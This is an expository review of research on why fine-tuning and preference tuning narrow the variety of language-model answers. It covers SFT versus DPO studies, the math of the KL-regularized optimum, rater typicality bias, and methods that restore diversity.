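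Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in random choices, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number below 50. They gave OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 models 15 such tasks and began the model's reply with one of 100 phrases, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "tyty ur # is". For each phrase they collected 2,000 valid answers. The base model's preferences depended heavily on the phrase. When picking a digit, for example, it favored 7 after one phrase and 1 after another. After SFT, all 100 phrases produced nearly the same distribution of answers, which closely resembled one of the 100 distributions that the base model had produced.

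The later stages instead moved probability toward answers that were already common. Samanta and colleagues measured this with the set of answers that made up 90% of the matching base distribution. Over all of post-training, the probability on that set rose to 1.43 times the base model's level in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3, though part of this rise happened during SFT. The pattern did not hold for integers from 1 to 500, which had too many possible answers for this measure.

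The researchers compare the process to a liquid that crystallizes around a seed and then settles. The comparison is less predictive than it sounds because they chose the seed after training, as the closest of 100 candidates, which makes a close match easier to find. The same objection applies to their finding that a seed from one family's base model also fits the other family's SFT model. Predicting the seed before training would be a stronger test, which they leave for future work.

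Even so, the experiment separates two effects that other studies combine. SFT makes the model give the same distribution of answers however the request is framed, and the later stages make that distribution more concentrated. A study that uses only one wording per question will miss much of the first effect.

### The case for blaming DPO

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the collapse to DPO, the opposite conclusion from most of this work. Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The main measure was the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. In the Zephyr models, this share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO.

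Those percentages amount to three questions after SFT and eight after DPO, which is little evidence for the conclusion. The average number of groups per question, which uses all the data, fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO. By that measure, SFT and DPO narrowed the answers about equally. In Tulu 3, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning, and only one question ended with a single group. Liu takes this to mean that the effect of DPO depends on the recipe. The claim against DPO is therefore based on one family of models.

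A different measurement gives Liu's view more support. The average entropy of the next token in the Zephyr models, converted to bits, was 1.70 for the base model, 1.52 after SFT and 1.12 after DPO. DPO therefore reduced next-token entropy more than twice as much as SFT did, even though the two had similar effects on whole answers.

Liu found the largest effect in Qwen3-14B, where the share of single-group questions rose from 1% in the base model to 28.5% in the finished assistant. Qwen's developers have not released an intermediate version, so nobody can tell which training stage caused the increase. The size of the increase also depends on answer length. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit from 40 tokens to 200 lowered the assistant's share from 32% to 8%, since longer answers can differ more in wording.

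### Does imitation have to narrow the answers?

Even if SFT accounts for so much of the loss, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that imitation itself doesn't make a model repetitive. SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its examples, so a model that imitated them perfectly would be exactly as varied as they are.

To make this precise, they use the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For a model that gives answer a with probability q(a), this is C(q) = Σ q(a)². For the distribution p that the training examples come from, it is C(p). They prove that C(p) and C(q) differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from p to q, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the examples. SFT works by reducing this divergence. If it falls to 0.01 (in natural-logarithm units),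 the two match probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, or ten percentage points.

A model trained on few examples may be far from this limit. Skobelev and colleagues show that its average gap is then the sum of three terms:

average C(q) − C(p) = variance + |b|² + 2p·b

Here b is the model's average error on each answer. The variance term reflects chance differences between training runs and can only make samples agree more. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but half of the training runs produce a model that splits 70–30 and the other half produce one that splits 30–70. The average error is zero, but two samples from any one of these models match 58% of the time rather than 50%.

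The squared error |b|² also raises agreement, but the last term can raise or lower it. If people give one of two answers 90% of the time and the model still gives each half the time, the last term is negative and outweighs the others. Two samples from the model then match 50% of the time, compared with 82% for two people's answers. So a badly fitted model can be too varied as well as too uniform.

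The researchers tested this on four small assistants, using answers to three large surveys of public opinion. They told each model a respondent's demographic group and asked it to choose one of the listed options. Before training, three of the four models gave answers that were too uniform. At the median, their answers matched each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those of people in the same group. After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models were within 10% of the human rate on every survey. Smaller training sets could make the answers more uniform. On one survey, the model that began closest to the human rate rose to 2.2 times that rate before falling back.

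They repeated the test with human solutions to programming problems, comparing the structure of the programs. Two of the models started out more varied than the humans and two less varied, and SFT moved all four toward the human level. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) also brought a small model's survey answers closer to the public's, including on questions it had not seen in training. However, Jo found that a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

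The models are small and the tasks narrow, and the median can be good even when errors on single questions are large. But the results are consistent with those from Olmo 3, where a second round of SFT on broader data increased variety. SFT narrows a model when the training examples are too few or less varied than what the model would otherwise produce.

### Removing errors and narrowing valid answers

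A model that gets half its sums wrong gives more varied answers than one that gets them all right, so training can reduce variety in a desirable way by removing errors. To check whether it also removes correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks where a program can check the answer and measured embedding diversity once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. If the difference between the base model and the assistant disappears among correct answers, the lost variety consisted of mistakes. If it remains, training has also removed valid alternatives.

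| Task | Share of the drop that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | less than 10% |

The order makes sense given what counts as correct on each task. An answer passes IFEval if it meets requirements such as a set format, and its content can be almost anything, so there are many valid answers that training could remove. A coding problem has a fixed purpose and allows less variation. The coding result also depends on how variety is measured. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs directly, the Think models' solutions were noticeably more uniform than the base model's.

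The percentages also make the split look cleaner than it is. The split requires at least two correct answers to a problem, and a weak base model gives that many mostly on easier problems, so the two models' correct answers may come from somewhat different sets of problems.

The lost alternatives can be useful even when each answer is right. A common technique is to sample many answers and take the most frequent. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24% but the Think model's by only 0.4%, because the Think model's 16 answers were nearly always the same. The base model was right in about half its attempts, and its wrong answers varied, so the right answer was often the most frequent. Narrowing can also make an error permanent instead of removing it. On TruthfulQA, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate than a single answer did, because the models tended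 to settle on the misconception the question was designed to test.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* reaches a more favorable conclusion about preference tuning by counting answers differently. The researchers wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the kind of input a function would receive but not what the function should do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs, even if their code differed. The researchers compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They also tested 100 story prompts, using GPT-4.1 mini to judge quality and similarity.

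The base models' programs were the most varied by ordinary embedding diversity, but very few of them worked. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models were less varied than the others, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they scored higher when the diversity measure accounted for validity. As a hypothetical example, a base model might write 100 programs of which only 10 work, all doing different things. If a tuned model writes 80 working programs that do 40 different things, its working programs are more repetitive, but they still do four times as many different things as the base model's.

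So this result is consistent with the finding that the range of valid answers narrows. It shows that someone who wants many usable ideas may still be better off with the tuned model. It is only weak evidence of how often two samples agree, since a model can produce more distinct programs in total while repeating its most common one far more often.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) suggest another reason why the loss may be smaller than it looks. A tuned model may put into one answer what a base model would spread over several. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, drawing five answers to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests. On the disputed questions, answers averaged 37 words from the base model and 412 from the chat model. The similarity between answers, measured by shared words, was 0.17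 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model.

GPT-4 then classified each answer as yes, no, both or other. The base model mostly took one side, and its five answers to a question often disagreed. The chat model presented both sides much more often and more consistently. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from variety across answers to variety within each answer. They also looked for useful content missing from the chat model's answers to the open-ended requests. When a base model's answer contained something the chat model's answer lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base model's answer unhelpful.

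Lake and colleagues also put a few worked examples in the base model's prompt. Its similarity score on the disputed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.23, about a third of the way to the chat model's score. On the open-ended requests, it rose more than half of the way. Part of the gap between base models and assistants therefore disappears without any training. Length alone does not explain the rest, since GPT-3.5's answers were much shorter than the chat model's and even more alike.

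The argument works best for long answers to questions with several sides. It cannot explain why a model keeps naming the same tree, because a one-word answer has no room for alternatives. Error removal cannot explain it either, since a birch is as valid as an oak. Neither explains why tuned models kept answering 7 when West and Potts asked for a random number, a task in which repetition is itself an error. So training does remove valid answers when the options are equally good.

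### How much of this is due to preference tuning?

Preference tuning's direct share of the loss of variety differs widely between recipes. In the Olmo 3 experiment, DPO accounts for about a third of the Instruct model's loss and very little of the Think model's. In the one-word tests, it accounts for between 5% and 24% of the fall in entropy. It matches SFT only in Zephyr. A small share in one pipeline doesn't mean that preference tuning is harmless in general. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment with summaries, RLHF removed much of the variety that SFT had left.

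The order of the stages also affects these shares, because SFT comes first and DPO can remove only the variety that remains. None of the five stage-by-stage studies applied DPO directly to a base model, which would show its effect without SFT. The Olmo results are also limited evidence about human raters and any typicality bias they have, because the preference data for those models came largely from comparisons between models.

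Preference tuning may also narrow answers indirectly, through the SFT data. The examples for the Instruct models included answers by GPT models that OpenAI had tuned on human preferences. A model trained on such answers could pick up their narrowness during SFT, before its own preference tuning begins. The narrowing would then look like an effect of SFT, even though it came from preference tuning in an earlier model. None of these studies tested this inference. A direct test would train the same base model three times on the same prompts, using answers from a different source each time: people, models that had only been through SFT, and preference-tuned models.

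The limited evidence is mixed on whether models inherit narrow answers from tuned teachers. The random-word tool that kept returning "serendipity" shows how a model's habit could enter through synthetic data, and Skobelev and colleagues' results show that human answers can restore variety. But Parikh notes that DeepSeek v3.2 also has model-written reasoning in its ancestry and is among the least conventional models in the census. Base models also ranked many of the usual favorites first before any SFT, so inheritance from tuned teachers can explain only part of the narrowing, unless those favorites came from assistant-written text in the base models' training data.

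## How does the training objective turn a slight preference into one dominant answer?

The experiments on separate training stages found that base models often slightly favor the answers that later dominate. Human raters may slightly favor them too. The objective of preference tuning can amplify a slight preference into near-certainty, and a short calculation shows by how much. The same calculation implies that training should leave equally good answers in their original proportions. In practice it often doesn't, so the objective's ideal solution explains only part of the narrowing.

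### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y) the probability under the reference model, and R(y) the answer's reward. RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward, the average reward of the model's samples. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, which grows as the model favors answers that the reference model rarely gives.

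Without the KL term, a model maximizes its reward by giving the highest-scoring answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that split raters 51 to 49. A model that maximizes reward alone always gives the answer with the slight majority. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) presents the KL penalty as the obvious remedy.

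To see what the penalty achieves, define a new distribution π*, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(R(y)/β):

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives R(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)]

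The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimum. DPO has the same optimum.

Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp[(R(a) − R(b))/β]

The final odds between two answers therefore depend only on their starting odds, the difference in their rewards, and β.

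### From votes to rewards

Developers usually turn raters' comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the share of raters who prefer a to b is

exp(R(a)) / [exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b))]

The reward difference is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60% of raters prefer a, the difference is log(60/40), or about 0.405. Any consistent preference among raters, such as a mild preference for conventional text, would create such a difference.

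Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "oak" or "birch" when asked to name a tree, and 60% of raters prefer "oak". At the optimum, the odds of "oak" over "birch" are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β.

| β | Odds of "oak" over "birch" | Share of "oak" | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 0.004 |

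At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.1 it outputs "birch" about once in 60 samples, although two in five raters prefer it.

Slocum and colleagues prove the general version of this result. With two possible answers, each one's probability is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so p is raised to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. However, only the ratio of reward to β matters, so rescaling the rewards changes the effective β, and β values from different training recipes are not strictly comparable.

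The result applies to trivial choices as much as to contested opinions. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms, neither of which a rater strongly prefers. If the votes happen to split 52 to 48, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 uses the first word 99.97% of the time.

Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes useful. The Bradley–Terry model treats a 60–40 split the same way whether 40% of raters hold a different view or every rater makes a mistake 40% of the time. In the second case, amplification removes errors, much as a vote does. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the study's preference data, and much of that disagreement may be noise.

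### Equally good answers

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their odds stay the same as in the reference model. A model that starts at 60% "oak" and 40% "birch" stays there at every value of β. Bad answers lose probability, and the equally rewarded good answers share it in their original proportions.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two answers earn the same reward, the ideal tuned model keeps the reference model's relative preference between them. This matters most for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1. If the reference model gives one correct solution 99% of the time, so does the ideal tuned model, and lowering β doesn't make the rarer solution more likely. When rewards differ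 even slightly, a low β greatly magnifies the difference. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before tuning. They conclude that a collapsed model is often a correct solution to its training problem.

Between these cases, β determines whether the reference model or the reward has more influence. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, GX-Chen and colleagues compared a common answer with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1. The formula gives the two equal probability at β = 0.132, and the simulated model did switch from the common answer to the rarer one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. So a lower β doesn't always reduce variety. If "oak" starts at 10% and 60% of raters prefer it, lowering β from 1 first brings the two trees closer in probability,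 until they are equal at about β = 0.18, and then makes "oak" dominant.

### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, though they mean different things by this. The attribution is surprising because developers added the penalty to prevent collapse.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to the penalty, which uses a single weight, β, to reward both entropy and answers that are likely under the reference model. When a developer lowers β so that the model can move away from the reference model, the reward for entropy also falls, and the answer that the majority prefers becomes dominant.

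Xiao and colleagues examine how the penalty preserves the reference model's preferences. They set β = 1, where tuning no longer amplifies the majority preference, and assume a perfect reward model. Even then, the tuned model matches the raters only if the reference model gave the answers equal probability. If the reference model answers "birch" 99% of the time and 60% of raters prefer "oak", the optimal tuned model still answers "birch" 98.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this preference collapse. The dominant answer in this case is the one the reference model already gave most often, even if most raters prefer another.

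The same formula produces both effects at different values of β. With the same starting point and raters, "oak" would get 1.5% of the samples at β = 1, 37% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05. At the values of β that developers typically use, a reward difference can overcome all but the most lopsided starting odds, so Xiao and colleagues' mechanism matters most when rewards are nearly tied.

Their evidence that reference models are so lopsided is also weaker than it looks. They drew two responses to each prompt from Llama 2 and from OPT, and found that the reference model usually gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one response, while the reward model's split was much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens and shrinks as the text grows. But there are vastly more long texts than short ones, so a model can assign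 a tiny probability to any particular long answer and still give long answers most of the time. Lopsided pairs therefore do not show that a model's answers are alike in content.

Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the form of the penalty. The standard version, reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's own samples, so dropping an answer adds little to the penalty. Forward KL averages over the reference model's samples and penalizes dropped answers heavily. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls this choice a neglected key to the loss of diversity, and Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, also see reverse KL as a central constraint because it anchors the model to its reference. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that either version can have a varied or a collapsed optimum, depending mainly on β and the rewards, and that neither favors the rarer of two tied answers.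 Xiao and colleagues likewise prove that switching to another divergence doesn't remove the inherited bias.

Forward KL slows the collapse considerably compared with reverse KL, but one answer still dominates. In the 60–40 example at β = 0.1, the optimum is 89% "oak" under GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for forward KL, compared with 98% under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, the forward KL optimum is about 99% "oak", while reverse KL leaves "birch" a chance of less than one in 10¹⁷.

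### When training misses the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment whose result the optimum does not explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and any other output earned 0. Across a range of β values and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one of the two numbers. In most of these runs it was 1, which the base model already favored, and in the rest it was 2.

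With tied rewards, the optimal model would have kept the base model's odds. A strong initial preference for 1 could have survived training, but no value of β turns it into a preference for 2. The runs that ended on 2 must have drifted away from the optimum during training.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for such drift. They leave the KL penalty out and follow the probabilities as training gradually raises the expected reward. For two answers i and j, the odds change at the rate

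d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. The advantage is multiplied by p because the model learns from the answers it samples, and it samples common answers more often. So if two answers are equally good, the more common one gets a larger boost and becomes even more common.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a single wrong answer the other 50%. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. If training follows the equation until the wrong answer's probability falls to 1%, the split between the two correct answers goes from 60–40 to about 83–17, whereas the KL-regularized optimum would have left it at 60–40.

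If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change apart from random drift. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in calling collapse inevitable even with equal rewards and under any regularization. Amplification requires some answers to earn lower rewards than others, and it slows as those answers disappear. A KL penalty also gives the objective a single optimum in which every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves. But that probability could be 0.0001%, so the paper's conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse is too strong. In the experiment with 1 and 2, nearly every run collapsed despite the KL penalty.

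Sinha and colleagues isolated the feedback in a simpler experiment. A program moved through a grid toward one of two endings that earned the same reward. One could be reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. The program found both endings early in training, but GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, then drove it to the ending with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, even with an entropy bonus.

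*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason why training may miss the optimum, which is that the network may be unable to represent it. The target then becomes the best distribution the network can produce. When β is small, a distribution that gives valid answers slightly more often scores higher on the training objective than one closer to the reference model, however much variety it loses. The paper's qualitative prediction would explain why a low β narrows the range of valid answers even when they all have the same reward, which would not happen at the ideal optimum.

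These accounts differ on which answer becomes dominant. Where rewards differ and β is low, the raters' favorite should dominate. Where rewards are tied, the reference model's favorite should keep its lead at the optimum. During actual training it should extend that lead, though chance sometimes produces a different winner.

### Giving entropy its own weight

If the objective causes the narrowing, changing the objective should reverse it. Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning splits the KL penalty into two parts, so that entropy gets its own weight α and closeness to the reference model keeps the weight β. The optimum becomes proportional to π₀^(β/α) × p^(1/α). In the example of the two trees, with β = 0.1, setting α to 0.2 gives 88% "oak" instead of 98%, and setting it to 1 restores the raters' 60%.

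The effect resembles a higher sampling temperature, but it flattens the probabilities of whole answers rather than single tokens. The answers keep their order of likelihood, so nonsensical answers remain the least likely.

The researchers trained an already tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preferences, once with DPO and once with Soft Preference Learning at various values of α. They then drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and a better trade-off than sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens in six. In the stories about a doctor, doubling α relative to β replaced the recurring Dr. Amelia with other names, though one of the new stories also mentions a Brenden without explaining who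 he is.

Quality fell as α rose, and the best results came with α well below 1, the value at which the model should in theory give answers in proportion to the raters' votes. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium math problems. Extra variety helped only when the model had many attempts at hard problems. With 128 attempts at the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10%.

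These results confirm that the weight on entropy controls how varied the answers are. They are weaker evidence about what caused the loss of variety, because an entropy bonus would make answers more varied regardless of what had narrowed them.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy shows that a model can match raters' preferences more closely without giving more varied answers. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy term covering all responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. With Llama 2 at β = 1, this reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. At β = 0.1, it reduced the mismatch from 1.53 to as little as 1.33, but entropy fell from 0.92 to between 0.82 and 0.90.

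### Rewarding rare answers

A more direct test is to favor rare answers among the acceptable ones. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of each acceptable answer by just enough to cancel its disadvantage under the reference model. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the answer appears among the current samples. On reasoning puzzles with a known set of valid solutions, a language model trained this way found 44% of the solutions in one domain, up from 16%, and 61% in another, up from 10%.

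The altered reward that GX-Chen and colleagues used had a less clear effect on open-ended chat. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it gave between 4.1 and 4.6 functionally different answers per creative prompt, compared with about 3.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning. But embedding diversity fell from 0.22 before training to 0.19 afterward with either kind of reward.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO objective but change the pairs the model is trained on. For each prompt, they sample a pool of answers and score them with a reward model. They then use the rarest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the most typical of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one, where ordinary DPO would use the best and the worst. A threshold sets how far below the top score an answer may fall and still count as high-scoring.

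One of their experiments tests tied rewards almost directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. For ordinary DPO, they labeled correctly formatted answers as preferred and badly formatted ones as rejected, which gave the model no reason to favor one name over another. They trained some models on a fixed set of samples and others "online", on fresh samples from the model as it changed, then drew 10,000 answers from each. They report distinct items as a share of valid answers. That share falls as more answers become valid, even if the number of distinct items stays the same, so the table shows approximate counts calculated from their figures.

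| Model | Valid answers | Distinct names | Distinct cities | Distinct occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4,550 | 1,390 | 630 | 1,270 |
| DPO, fixed samples | 9,930 | 2,280 | 1,040 | 2,770 |
| DPO, online | 10,000 | 1,160 | 320 | 1,080 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization, online | 9,980 | 5,190 | 4,530 | 6,490 |

With fixed samples, the counts don't clearly show that DPO narrowed the answers. With online training, the model produced fewer distinct names, cities and occupations than before training, even though it gave more than twice as many valid answers. This narrowing among tied answers fits the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, because a name that becomes more common during online training also appears more often in the next training pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues make the same point about online training in general. Preferring rare names reversed the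 effect with almost no loss of valid answers.

Quality fell more on tasks where it is a matter of degree. When the task was to list five words for a story with a given title, the new method produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, with quality 6.4% lower according to a reward model. The original Llama model then wrote full stories from those words. These stories had only 15% more distinct words than those written from the DPO model's lists, and their quality was about 2% lower. A looser threshold raised the gain in distinct words to 30% and the loss of quality to 7%.

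## Do human raters favour typical text, and does that explain the narrowing?

Preference tuning can turn small differences in reward into large differences in probability, so a slight but consistent taste among raters could decide which answer dominates. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters tend to prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers, which they call typicality bias. They consider this bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, which they say would remain even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more preference data would not help, because raters share the bias and it doesn't average out like random error.

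### Why raters might prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues base the hypothesis on four ideas from psychology. The mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often. Under the availability heuristic, people judge things that come easily to mind to be more likely. Research on processing fluency suggests that text seems truer and better when it is easy to take in. According to schema congruity theory, people examine information less critically when it fits their expectations.

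However, one of the works they cite on schema congruity, a 1989 paper on product evaluation by Joan Meyers-Levy and Alice Tybout, found that people preferred moderately unexpected products to fully expected ones. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found a similar pattern in machine-written text. In that study, 146 crowd workers rated 100 sentences that varied in how likely they were under a language model. Ratings generally rose with likelihood but fell for the most likely sentences. Those sentences were poor partly because they were repetitive, so the drop may matter less for current models. Still, both results are reasons to doubt that raters' approval rises steadily with typicality.

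### The test on HelpSteer

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues needed a measure of how typical a text is. They used the probability that a base model gives it, since a base model has learned from a vast amount of existing text. They then split the reward into two parts:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here R_true is the answer's real merit, π₀ is the probability the base model gives that answer, and α is the weight of the bias towards typical text. They also include a noise term, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. If α is above zero, raters reward typical text for being typical.

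The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log-likelihood per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see whether the likelier answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. It did, with α estimated at 0.57 using Llama and 0.65 using GLM. Each estimate had a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

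The effect is moderate. When one answer's advantage in average log-likelihood was one standard deviation, it got the higher rating about 59% of the time (odds of between 1.42 and 1.47 to 1). Zhang and colleagues also analyzed all 28,283 pairs, including those that differed in correctness, and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor. This gave slightly lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

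They repeated a simpler version of the test on four other datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often the base model assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer. If preference and probability were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

| Dataset | Source of the judgments | Preferred answer was likelier |
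|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe these rates as 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but two of the five TL;DR rates are below that range, and 51.6% could be due to chance. Most of these datasets also lack separate correctness ratings. If language models tend to give correct answers higher probability, raters who simply prefer correct answers will appear to have a typicality bias.

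UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, yet they favoured likely text about as much as human labels did, which complicates the psychological explanation. GPT-4 may have learned this preference from human raters during its own tuning, or language models may favour likely text for other reasons.

### From a bias in the ratings to one dominant answer

At the optimum of preference tuning, each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β), as the calculation from the training objective showed. Zhang and colleagues put their version of the reward into this formula, with the base model as the reference model. Since exp(α log π₀(y)/β) is the same as π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

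π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it cancels out, leaving the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to sum to one. Any positive α increases the most common answer's share of the total probability. The answers keep their original proportions if there is no bias, because α is then zero.

Suppose a base model chooses among four equally good answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7.

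| Base model | After raising to the power 6.7 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 86.6% |
| 30% | 12.6% |
| 20% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.008% |

The most common answer's share more than doubles, to about 87%, and entropy falls from 1.85 bits to 0.62. The answer the base model gave one time in ten now appears about once in 12,500 samples.

This example shows how the mechanism works, but it doesn't estimate the effect in a real model, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token. The formula uses the total for the whole answer, which is the average multiplied by the number of tokens. For two answers of 200 tokens each, the corresponding power would be 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 200), or about 1.03. For one-token answers, the average and the total are the same, so the power would be 6.7, but nobody has checked whether a weight fitted to ordinary assistant answers also applies to single words.

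A power of 1.03 can still matter, because the total log-likelihoods of long answers differ so much. The odds of 1.42 to 1 describe the raters' choices directly, so they avoid the problem of length. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises these odds to the tenth power, so the raters' preference alone would multiply the model's original odds of giving the more typical answer rather than the other by about 33. A bias of the size found in HelpSteer could therefore have a large effect if the reward model learned it accurately and training reached the optimum.

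The formula also assumes that the reference model is the base model, but the reference is normally an SFT model. The optimum then multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β. If SFT has changed which answer is most likely, typicality bias may lower the new top answer's probability rather than raise it.

### Typical, or simply better?

The HelpSteer test holds correctness constant, but a correct answer can still be confusing, incomplete or badly organized. A base model may also assign such an answer a lower probability, because most published text is better written. Raters who mark it down for those faults are judging its quality, but their judgments would show up in the regression as typicality bias.

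Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found it hard to separate predictability from quality. They wanted pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability, measured as the average surprise per token under a base model from another family. They generated all the stories with the final Zephyr model. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs, but also made them worse. The two researchers read four of the pairs blind and scored each story from 1 to 5 for coherence. The stories generated at 1.0 all scored 5, while those generated at 1.3 scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. In the story that scored 2, a river on a map turns out not to have existed for centuries, and then someone seems to have erased it.

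The researchers also paired ordinary stories that differed in predictability. In the four pairs with the widest gaps, two of the less predictable stories had breaks in logic and scored 1 and 2. Across both methods, the researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. The sample is small, and half of it was selected for extreme gaps, but it still illustrates the problem, since a rater could prefer the more predictable story simply because it makes sense.

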